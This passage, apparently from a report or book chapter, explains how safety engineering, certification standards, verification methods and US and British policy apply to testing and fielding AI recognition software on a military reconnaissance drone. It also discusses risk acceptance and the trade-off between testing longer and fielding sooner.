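The figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that it had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. An aircraft with 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, all at that limit, would average one catastrophe every million hours from its systems alone.

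Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by running the finished system, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft has two sensors that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and only the loss of both is catastrophic. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the target. But if one failure in 100 is due to ice that blocks both sensors, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, 100 times too often. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to study whether failures are independent. It also rejects a calculation that meets the target if experience shows the failure can happen.

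This method works for parts that wear out or break at a known rate. Software doesn't wear out, and it fails whenever it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly. Regulators judge software mainly by how carefully people wrote and checked it.

### Software levels and the coverage rule

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that American and European regulators accept for software on aircraft. It sets more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm. One objective is to have tests for every high-level requirement.

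| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, with proof that it affects its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

At level A, someone other than the developer has to check 30 of the 71 objectives. The levels do not specify failure rates, so meeting all 71 objectives does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

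Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Code that no test ran may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program does something nobody asked for. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the level A rule, which DO-178C kept from its predecessor. For each condition in a decision, the tests must include a pair of cases showing that changing that condition alone changes the outcome.

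Suppose the drone's flight software contains the decision "A and (B or C)". The drone flies home if it is in the air (A) and has either lost its radio link (B) or run low on battery (C). Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests satisfy the rule:

| Test | A: in the air | B: link lost | C: battery low | Fly home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
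| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 show the effect of A, tests 1 and 3 show the effect of B, and tests 3 and 4 show the effect of C. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup>. With 36 conditions, near the upper end of what Hayhurst and colleagues found in real avionics, that means 37 tests instead of about 69 billion. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination would take almost 22 years.

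The four tests can miss a misplaced bracket. If the programmer wrote "(A and B) or C", the program would still pass all four tests, and the tests would still satisfy the rule. But a drone sitting on the ground with a low battery would start its rotors, perhaps while a soldier was changing the battery. Replacing test 2 with this case would expose the mistake and still satisfy the rule.

Tests that satisfy the rule can also miss a wrong number in the code. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a program that should check whether a value is at most 5,000. Tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy the rule, and both pass even if the programmer typed 500 instead. The researchers recommend testing just below, exactly on and just above the limit.

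### Why code coverage tells testers little about a neural network

A neural network's code multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up, layer after layer, so almost any picture makes all of it run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron helps process every input, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which want to sell such software, so they have no motive to invent obstacles to its approval.

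If someone replaced all the weights in the drone's recognition software with random numbers, that single test would still give full coverage, even though the software could no longer find tanks. Coverage can help reveal unwanted functions in ordinary software, where they may sit in lines that no test has run, but it can't do so in a network, whose mistakes come from weights that it uses all the time. The team should apply the rule to the ordinary code around the network, such as the code that decides to fly home or warns that conditions have left the operating domain.

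### What other industries ask for

Other industries also combine limited testing with analysis and outside checks. According to LDRA's *MC/DC*, a page from a testing-tool vendor, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 recommend aviation's strictest coverage rule at their highest levels.

| Standard or practice | What the maker claims | What counts as evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, industrial control systems | A safety function fails dangerously no more often than its level allows (at the strictest, less than once in 100 million hours of continuous use) | Hazard analysis, calculated hardware failure rates, and development and test methods set for each level | An independent person, department or organisation, depending on the level |
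| ISO 26262, cars | Faults in the electronics create no unreasonable risk | Hazard analysis, graded development methods, and tests with deliberately injected faults | Reviewers who have to be more independent at higher levels |
| ISO 21448, driver assistance and automated driving | The system creates no unreasonable risk even when nothing is broken | Analysis of conditions that could mislead the system, tests in known hazardous scenes, and a search for unknown ones | The manufacturer's reviewers, and a regulator where the law requires approval |
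| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | The vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use | A safety case backed by analysis, simulation, tests and data from use | An assessor independent of the people who wrote the case |
| British nuclear practice, reactor protection | The system shuts the reactor down when it should | A record of careful development, separate examination of the finished software, and statistical tests | Independent assessors and the national regulator |

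ISO 21448 fits the drone's main problem best because it covers cases like recognition software missing a tank in snow, where no part has broken and the program is running as its developers built it. The standard classifies scenes by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and calls for manufacturers to reduce both known and unknown hazards. Snow is a known hazard for the drone, while a man dressed as a fir tree was an unknown hazard for the Marines' sentry system until someone tried it.

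The safety case in UL 4600 is a written argument that the product is safe enough. Richard and colleagues divide such a case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them, and warn that the claims and evidence can look convincing when nobody has examined the argument. The drone's team might claim that the software marks fewer than 1 ambulance in 100 in the mountains, and offer 299 failure-free scenes from the lowlands as evidence. The team would then have to argue that snow makes no difference, which a reviewer would reject at once. UL 4600 doesn't set how many miles or scenes are enough, so a weak reviewer could accept an inadequate case.

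Nuclear regulators limit the reliability that anyone may claim for software. British assessors rarely accept a claim that a computer-based protection system will fail less often than about once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Supporting that claim takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. This is practical because a computer can supply the temperatures and pressures, and the correct response is nearly always to shut down. If the plant needs greater reliability, its designers add a second protection system that works differently.

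### Proving a property for every input

A test checks one input, while a formal proof covers every input in a stated range. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that proved properties of 45 small neural networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. They proved, for instance, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They also found an input that violated another property.

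Each of these networks has 300 units. If a unit's input is positive, the unit is on and passes the input along. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed which units are off, the rest is simple linear arithmetic, but there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible on/off patterns. The solver avoids trying most of them. For example, if one unit's input stays between −1.4 and −0.8 over the whole range being checked, that unit is always off, which rules out half of the patterns.

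Such tools now handle much larger networks. By 2025 the test problems in VNN-COMP, their annual competition, had included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Proofs for image networks usually cover small changes to one picture. A proof might show that the drone's software keeps its box around a tank even if every pixel becomes up to 1 per cent brighter or darker. Falling snow changes many pixels far more than that, and a different photograph of the same tank needs a new proof.

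The main obstacle is stating the property to be verified, and more computing power won't remove it. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "close and approaching from the left" as a set of inequalities. But nobody can write a formula that picks out all pictures of tanks in snow, which is largely why a network is needed to recognize them.

### Shared errors in redundant systems

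A second system can catch a failure in the first, provided they don't fail on the same inputs. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Six programs made no mistakes on a million inputs, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times more often than if their failures had been independent.

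The students' programs were small by modern standards, so the factor of ten doesn't apply directly to other software, but it does show that using separate teams is not enough to make failures independent. Suppose the drone carries recognition software from two companies, and each program misses 10 tanks in 100. If the misses were independent, both programs would miss about one tank in 100, but if half of each program's misses are the same tanks under nets, both will miss at least five. The drone's team can measure the overlap by running both programs on the same scenes and counting the tanks that neither finds.

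A thermal camera is probably a better second system than another program for the same colour camera, because a net that hides a tank's shape may not hide its heat. The team still has to choose how to combine the two cameras' results. If the software draws a box whenever either camera detects a tank, it will miss fewer tanks but add the false alarms of both. Requiring a detection from both cameras reduces false alarms but increases misses. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European text on fail-safe design, lists redundancy as one of several principles and warns that using only one of them is "seldom adequate".

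### Run-time limiters

A run-time limiter overrides a complex system when that system leaves safe bounds. One example is the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the limiter takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The limiter's response doesn't depend on why the pilot failed to pull up, and engineers can check it thoroughly because it deals only with the aircraft's motion and the ground.

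A limiter works only if it can measure the danger and take a safe action in time. It can do both when the drone flies too low or leaves its permitted area, but not when the software marks an ambulance as a target, because no simple program can tell an ambulance from a tank.

The team could still write simple limits on what happens to the boxes. A separate program might hold back any report from within 200 metres of a mapped hospital until a second person has looked at the picture. If 60 per cent of wrongly marked ambulances are in those areas, the program would miss the other 40 per cent. An enemy who works out the rule could also park tanks beside the hospital to delay the artillery. Before agreeing to the rule, the commander should know that it protects the hospital but slows reports.

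### Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Careful development and outside review can both miss a false assumption. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its navigation software came from the Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. On the new rocket, a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value its 16-bit format could hold. The navigation computer shut down. Its backup, which ran the same program, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke apart.

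The official inquiry found that engineers had deliberately left that number unprotected because they believed it could never grow so large. They were right about the Ariane 4, so more tests on its flight path would not have revealed the problem. The navigation unit's specification did not include the Ariane 5's flight path, and nobody had run the real unit on a simulation of it, although the inquiry thought this was feasible. The calculation that failed was not useful after lift-off.

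The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly and the crews lost control. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe does not cover major failures, so this classification helped Boeing get approval for a design that relied on one sensor.

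The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the false sensor reading behind it. The simulator pilots therefore didn't experience the shaking control column and conflicting warnings that the crews later faced. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator.

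The FAA revised its guidance partly to carry out a 2020 change in US certification law, in which Congress required manufacturers to document failures and how long pilots take to respond to them. Wherever safety depends on the crew, the guidance now calls for verifying that the system gives the warning, that people will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. The FAA doesn't think anyone can yet calculate the probability of a crew error. The drone's team can at least measure its own operators' errors, and its comparison of operators with and without boxes should include the slow video link and radio calls they will have on operations.

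### Rules for learned components

Existing aviation standards assume that people write down what software should do and then check that it does it. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explained why engineers can't reliably use those standards for AI. Regulators have been working on replacements since then, but the main ones were still drafts in October 2026.

In Europe, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists a proposal of 10 November 2025 for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The agency drew them up in response to the EU's AI Act. They are general and still have to be applied to each part of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would do this in 2026, but EASA's own list, prepared for a conference that September, doesn't include one. The agency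 also published a draft of its third concept paper on AI on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with no human present, according to an EASA (2026) notice.

The international standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is late. In August 2025, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists it as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026. Guidance on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

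In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and AI in cars. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and covers the data, training and monitoring of learned components. It is a publicly available specification, which is guidance ISO issues before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

The aviation drafts compensate for the missing link between requirements and code with what EASA calls learning assurance. Developers have to show that their data suit the operating domain, keep separate data for training and testing, and record how they produced each version. They must also estimate how much worse the system may perform on new inputs than on those it has seen.

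Good records don't show how well the finished software works. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, the American aviation regulator, is concerned that the draft standard focuses on the development process at the expense of evaluating the system that will fly. The FAA wants evidence on the trained model itself, including its expected error, how much a small change in the input alters the output, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. An army that buys software from a contractor has good reason to side with the FAA, because it can test the finished software on its own range even if the contractor won't share the training data.

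The FAA began with an easy case, agreeing with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes meets the rules. The network is at level D, and the pilot can ignore it. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B, and the first edition of ED-324 is to cover only C and D. By aviation's scale, a wrong box that brought artillery down on a full ambulance would be catastrophic. If nothing else could stop that error, the drone's software would need level A, and neither EASA nor the draft standard yet offers a way to get a learned component approved at that level.

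### What carries over to war

Civil regulators assess a system on the assumption that nobody is trying to defeat it. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, recalls examining a student's 1960s program that supposedly understood drawings and questions about them, and repeatedly finding inputs that made it fail. The student's supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that "the system was not designed for antagonistic users". An army can't give that answer, because its enemy is antagonistic by definition.

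Multiplying small probabilities is the safety-engineering method that carries over worst to combat. If ordinary dust blinds a drone's colour camera in 1 scene in 100 and an unrelated fault stops its thermal camera in 1 scene in 100, the drone loses both in 1 scene in 10,000. But an enemy with smoke that blocks both light and heat can blind both cameras whenever it likes. Having two cameras still forces the enemy to find such smoke, which may be expensive or scarce, but the team can't assume that both will fail in only 1 scene in 10,000.

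The FAA has a rule that suits war better. When engineers calculate the chance of a failure, they must normally assume that any specific condition the aircraft is designed for, such as flying in cloud, will occur. The drone's team should assume the same of snow and of every measure the enemy can use. The team can then estimate how often the software fails when there is a net, without guessing how often there will be one.

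Civil aviation also depends on experience that armies lack. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because decades of service have shown that aircraft designed to them are acceptably safe. A new drone has no such history, and the enemy may change tactics before the drone acquires one. When data are missing for a new system, the FAA asks for extra caution in the analysis or design, which the manufacturer may relax after collecting data in service. The brigade would do the same by watching all the footage above the snow line, but it should relax this precaution more slowly than an airline would, because a quiet month may only mean that the enemy was elsewhere.

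Independent checking transfers well from safety-critical engineering to military algorithms, though it is easy to do badly. EASA suggests that a tool used by an approved organisation may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An operator who can see the drone's detection boxes is not an independent check, because of automation bias. A second operator who searches the same footage without the boxes is much closer to one, but needs as much time as a search without the software.

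Regulators can also ground a civil aircraft when an assumption turns out to be wrong, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX for 20 months. A brigade in contact with the enemy can't go that long without reconnaissance, but it can turn off the recognition software and keep flying the drone, as long as it still has enough operators trained to search the footage without the software's help.

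## Deciding to field the system and when to test it again

The brigade is about to leave, and the drone's team has six weeks of results. Someone now has to judge whether results from a lowland range justify relying on the software in the mountains, and someone with authority over the brigade has to accept the remaining risk.

### An assurance case for the drone

An assurance case links claims about a system to the evidence for them, much as a civil safety case does. The British armed forces have long required safety cases for dangerous equipment. Their standard requires an argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment, so a safety case written for use in lowlands doesn't cover use in mountains.

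The team first narrows its main claim from "the drone is ready" to one the evidence can support. The narrower claim could be that for the next 90 days, below the snow line, by day or at dusk, an operator who watches all the footage from one drone may use the software's boxes as an aid. Each phrase limits the claim to what the team has shown. For example, the claim specifies one drone because the team hasn't shown that one operator can handle four.

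Suppose the team's two remaining runs of 299 scenes with ambulances, one at midday and one at dusk, produced no failures. The case might then look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The software boxes fewer than 1 ambulance in 100 | No failures in 299 scenes at midday and 299 at dusk | The team filmed every scene in the lowlands |
| It finds most armoured vehicles that have no net over them | 95 of 100 at midday and 88 of 100 at dusk | The vehicles were the brigade's own |
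| Operators still notice tanks without a box | They reported 4 of the 15 tanks that the software missed | The evidence contradicts the claim |
| Operators get a warning when the drone leaves its operating domain | The warning appeared on all 20 test flights outside the domain | None of the flights met snow |

The third claim fails because operators without boxes had found 12 of those 15 tanks. The team could have a second person search the same footage without boxes, though the brigade would need an extra operator for each drone. It could also retrain the operators and measure them again. Deleting the row would make the case look stronger by hiding the failure from the commander.

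The first claim depends on an unstated assumption that ambulances in the mountains look like ambulances in the lowlands. This may well be true below the snow line, but the team should state the assumption and justify it. Outside reviewers can then look for ways each claim could be false despite the evidence, and ask what rules out each possibility.

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently written a safety case for the aircraft but missed this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Nearly everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over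 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Residual risk is easier to judge as a number of events than as a rate. If the brigade's drones film 20,000 scenes with ambulances in a year, they will film about 4,900 in 90 days. At 1 in 100, the highest rate consistent with the team's claim, the software would box about 49 ambulances. If operators reject four in five of those boxes, about ten ambulances would reach the artillery as reported targets.

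The true rate may be much lower, because software that never boxes an ambulance would also pass 299 scenes. But the team hasn't shown that it is lower, and the prospect of ten boxed ambulances may worry a commander who was reassured by the test result. The team could have a second person check every report before the guns fire. If that person independently rejects four in five of the errors, the number falls from ten to about two.

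Military Standard 882E requires more senior officials to accept larger risks. A risk counts as high if it could kill people and will probably do so at some point in the system's life. Only the service's top acquisition official may accept a high risk, and a representative of the users must agree. Programme managers may accept medium and low risks. After the Nimrod inquiry, the British Ministry of Defence went further and appointed duty holders, named officers who are personally accountable for risks to life in the activities they run.

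The acquisition official can judge whether the drone is fit for the army in general, but only the brigade's commander knows this valley, its hospitals and how tired the operators are, so both need to accept the drone. The commander's acceptance should record the ten ambulances, the conditions of use and an expiry date, so that the brigade's next commander knows these details and not just that the drone was approved.

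### What American rules require

The Department of Defense last reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, but sets no failure rate or number of trials. The standard rises with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so officials have to decide how much stronger the evidence must be for a weapon that could hit a crowd than for one that could hit only an empty boat.

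An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Before fielding, they must verify that:

- tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do
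- developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- operators understand its limits and can switch its functions on and off
- someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, its data and its use
- lawyers have reviewed it

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects, and operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks by missiles, drones or other equipment. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify, although a system of that kind shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and the normal purchasing approvals.

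In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so it does not allow officials to skip the tests. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the department to tell Congress about such waivers.

The directive does not cover the unarmed drone, but that could change without any new code. If the headquarters sent each box directly to guns that fired automatically, the drone, the network and the guns together would select and engage targets with no operator involved. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes resolving such disputes by updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

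The question is becoming more pressing. A Bloomberg article republished by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision describes a future in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them, whereas humans now start them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a future arrangement, but tests of the present arrangement would provide little evidence about the new one.

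For decision aids like the drone's software, testers rely on more general guidance. In December 2024, the operational test office issued a manual that sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The guidebooks for developmental testers contain advice that a programme manager can adapt or ignore.

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. It also called for standard test methods within 120 days and for plans for an AI test range, if money is available. Its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", which is what a stress test measures. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the department would balance fast adoption against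 the risk that enemies will manipulate its systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths.

The new directive was still not public in late September, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a South Korean newspaper article based on Washington Post reporting. It does not seem to have appeared by early December either. The department may have finished it without publishing it, but until the department publishes a replacement, outsiders can hold it only to the 2023 text.

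### British policy and legal reviews

British policy covers more systems than the American directive because it applies to defence AI in general, not only to weapons. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. Each part of the ministry that uses AI must appoint a senior officer responsible for it, and teams must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life. The riskiest proposals go to senior officials or ministers. The drone would fall under this policy even though it is unarmed. Like the American directive, JSP 936 lets the people who know the system decide how much testing it needs.

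Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must also determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol, while the United States hasn't but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Lawyers can't judge whether a learned system is lawful without the testers' help. A weapon is unlawful if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, and for an algorithm this depends on how often it confuses soldiers with civilians, and where. If the test report contains only one accuracy figure for all conditions, a lawyer might approve a weapon for open desert but have no basis for judging it in a town. The lawyers should therefore see the test plan early enough to request tests in the conditions they need, and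 should write the tested conditions into the approval.

Governments disagree about whether Article 36 covers the drone, which helps people choose targets but doesn't strike them. A cautious government would review it anyway, because the drone's errors can lead to the same unlawful attacks as a weapon's. Few governments publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence the lawyers demand.

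Talks at the United Nations have not produced a stronger common standard. Segye Ilbo, citing anonymous sources in the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats led last-minute changes to a draft on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2026. Negotiators removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that a human review AI-selected targets before an attack. The draft was not binding, but a later treaty could have built on it.

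### Whether anyone has the capacity to check

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone outside the services would judge their weapons. The May 2025 cut reduced its staff from 94 to 46, and Hegseth expected it to save more than $300 million a year. Under Directive 3000.09, the office approves operational test plans for the programmes it oversees and sets standards for the data those programmes collect after fielding. A programme that has left the oversight list still has to test its weapon, but no longer needs the office's approval for its test plan.

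The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found a similar shortage in the office that oversees responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that the department had 378 AI projects (use cases) in February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that the responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts, which is one person for every 126 projects. Those three people don't have to check every project, because the services do most of the work themselves, but they are supposed to give everyone else guidance and training.

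The department had also not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, and a council meant to share solutions between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO also questioned officials from ten projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this, but monitoring is much harder to add later if nobody has designed the system to record what it does.

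Armed forces also lose time by testing late, so more staff would solve only part of the problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated small rounds, keep a detailed digital model of the product and ask users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon's policies for its largest programmes mostly did not require these practices. GAO made 13 recommendations, and all were still open in March 2026. The Navy rejected one that would have required testers to plan for continuous user feedback. The Pentagon expects to finish the last of its revisions in January 2028.

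By then it may have a new command for autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and a 30 November memo set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin limited operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly.

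It isn't clear who would test them. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A provision in the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act would give a similar robotics command its own authority over operational tests. The command's testers would know the equipment and could try it with the units that will use it, but its commander would be judging systems that the command exists to field. That same conflict of interest led Congress to create the test office. The provision may not survive, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that support for the command in Congress was weak.

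The 2026 act had called for something more modest, a team to develop a common method for assessing the department's AI models. The Defense Innovation Unit's planned evaluation software could help with that if it lets a small staff rerun the same tests on many models.

### Testing within 30 days

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned models, which may not do what their users intend.

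Suppose the brigade wants to replace the language model inside its convoy-planning agent, and each trial is a planning exercise that lasts an hour. Working eight hours a day, the team would need just over 37 days to run the 299 trials required to show that fewer than 1 plan in 100 is unsound. In 30 days without a day off, it could run 240 trials. If all of them succeeded, the team could claim only a failure rate below about 1 in 80. One failure would raise the number of trials needed for the original claim to 473, which would take just over 59 days.

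Running the trials in parallel would take much less time. Four copies of the exercise, running eight hours a day, would finish 299 trials in ten days. Ten automated copies running day and night would need 30 hours. Marking the plans would then be the slowest part. If an officer spent 20 minutes on each plan, marking would take about 100 hours, or just over three working days for four officers.

A 30-day limit is therefore reasonable for software that testers can copy and whose answers they can mark quickly, but much less so when a trial needs a range, an opposing force or a particular season. Ten copies of the agent can't show how one agent behaves after six weeks of accumulating its own notes, unless simulated time runs faster than real time. Any flaw in the exercise also affects every copy, so if the exercise contains no false reports from the enemy, all 299 trials will miss any weakness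 in how the agent handles them.

The goal also doesn't have to determine when anyone relies on a model. A staff officer could use the new model to draft routine messages on day 30 while the brigade still uses the old version to plan convoys. But if the developer releases a new model every 60 days and testing takes 37, the brigade can use each one for only 23 days before the next arrives. The staff might do better to skip every other version.

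### The case for speed

Delaying a useful system can kill people, as can fielding a faulty one. In the comparison of drone operators, those working alone found 80 of 100 tanks, while those who had the software's boxes found 88. Every month without the software, the brigade misses tanks it could have found, and some of those tanks will fire on its soldiers. Test reports record the software's errors, but nobody writes a report on the soldiers who died because it was still being tested. Officials also have a personal reason to wait, because they may face an inquiry for approving a bad system but rarely face one for delaying a good one.

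In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq sent an urgent request for vehicles with V-shaped hulls, which deflect the blast of a roadside bomb. The Pentagon made these vehicles its top priority only in May 2007, when it bought thousands and continued testing while it shipped them. In the meantime, roadside bombs killed many troops in weaker vehicles. It is hard to say how many troops the new vehicles would have saved, but waiting another two years out of caution would clearly have been a mistake.

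Using a system in combat also reveals things that testers can't discover. An enemy changes its methods once a system appears, so the results of a long trial may be out of date by the time it ends. Ukraine invites foreign companies to try new weapons at the front through a government programme called Test in Ukraine. Developers there see real jamming and can change their software within days, an opportunity that no peacetime range offers.

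A directive that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 turns the argument into a rule for equipment that shoots down or jams drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials must treat delay in approving this equipment as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the process. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. They reuse test results from other services, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so some details may have changed.

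Much of this makes sense even if you want more testing. A second service gains nothing by repeating a safety review of the same equipment for the same use, and the directive forbids it unless a material change creates a new risk. Interim approval depends on test results, so it doesn't replace testing. Deciding what counts as the same use is difficult. A jammer that is safe at a remote base may disrupt aircraft near an airport. An official who has to sign a refusal but not an approval will be tempted to overlook that difference.

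Learning from use also requires someone to notice the failures and believe the people who report them. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly ever fired with a live warhead because torpedoes were expensive. Submarine crews soon reported that it ran under its targets, but the bureau responsible for torpedoes blamed the crews. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net in Australia, and the holes showed the torpedoes were running about 11 feet too deep. The Navy did not fix the last major fault, a firing pin that jammed on a direct hit, until autumn 1943. A few days of peacetime tests could have found both faults, but in combat it took almost two years, even though a torpedo that fails to explode is easy to notice.

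Some of an algorithm's failures are far less visible. If the drone's software misses a tank and the tank drives away, no one learns of the miss. People learn most from using a system when its failures are visible, repairs are quick and those harmed by its errors can report them. A new vehicle meets these conditions better than targeting software does, because civilians killed by a mistaken strike can't report the error.

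### When to stop testing

Both sides can use the same rule: keep testing while another month of tests prevents more expected harm than the month's delay causes. In symbols, the team should continue while

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, d is the chance that another month of tests finds it if it exists, H is the harm the fault would do in use before anyone corrected it, and C is the harm caused by a month's delay.

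Suppose the drone's software would save three lives a month by finding tanks sooner, so C is 3. The team thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a serious fault, such as boxes around a local type of ambulance that it has never filmed. If operators check the boxes, the fault would kill 20 people before the brigade noticed. If the boxes went straight to the artillery, it would kill 100. Each month of testing has a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault. As the tests find nothing, the chance that it exists falls:

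| Month of testing | Chance of a fault at the start | Deaths prevented if operators check | Deaths prevented if boxes go straight to the guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.5 | 12.5 |
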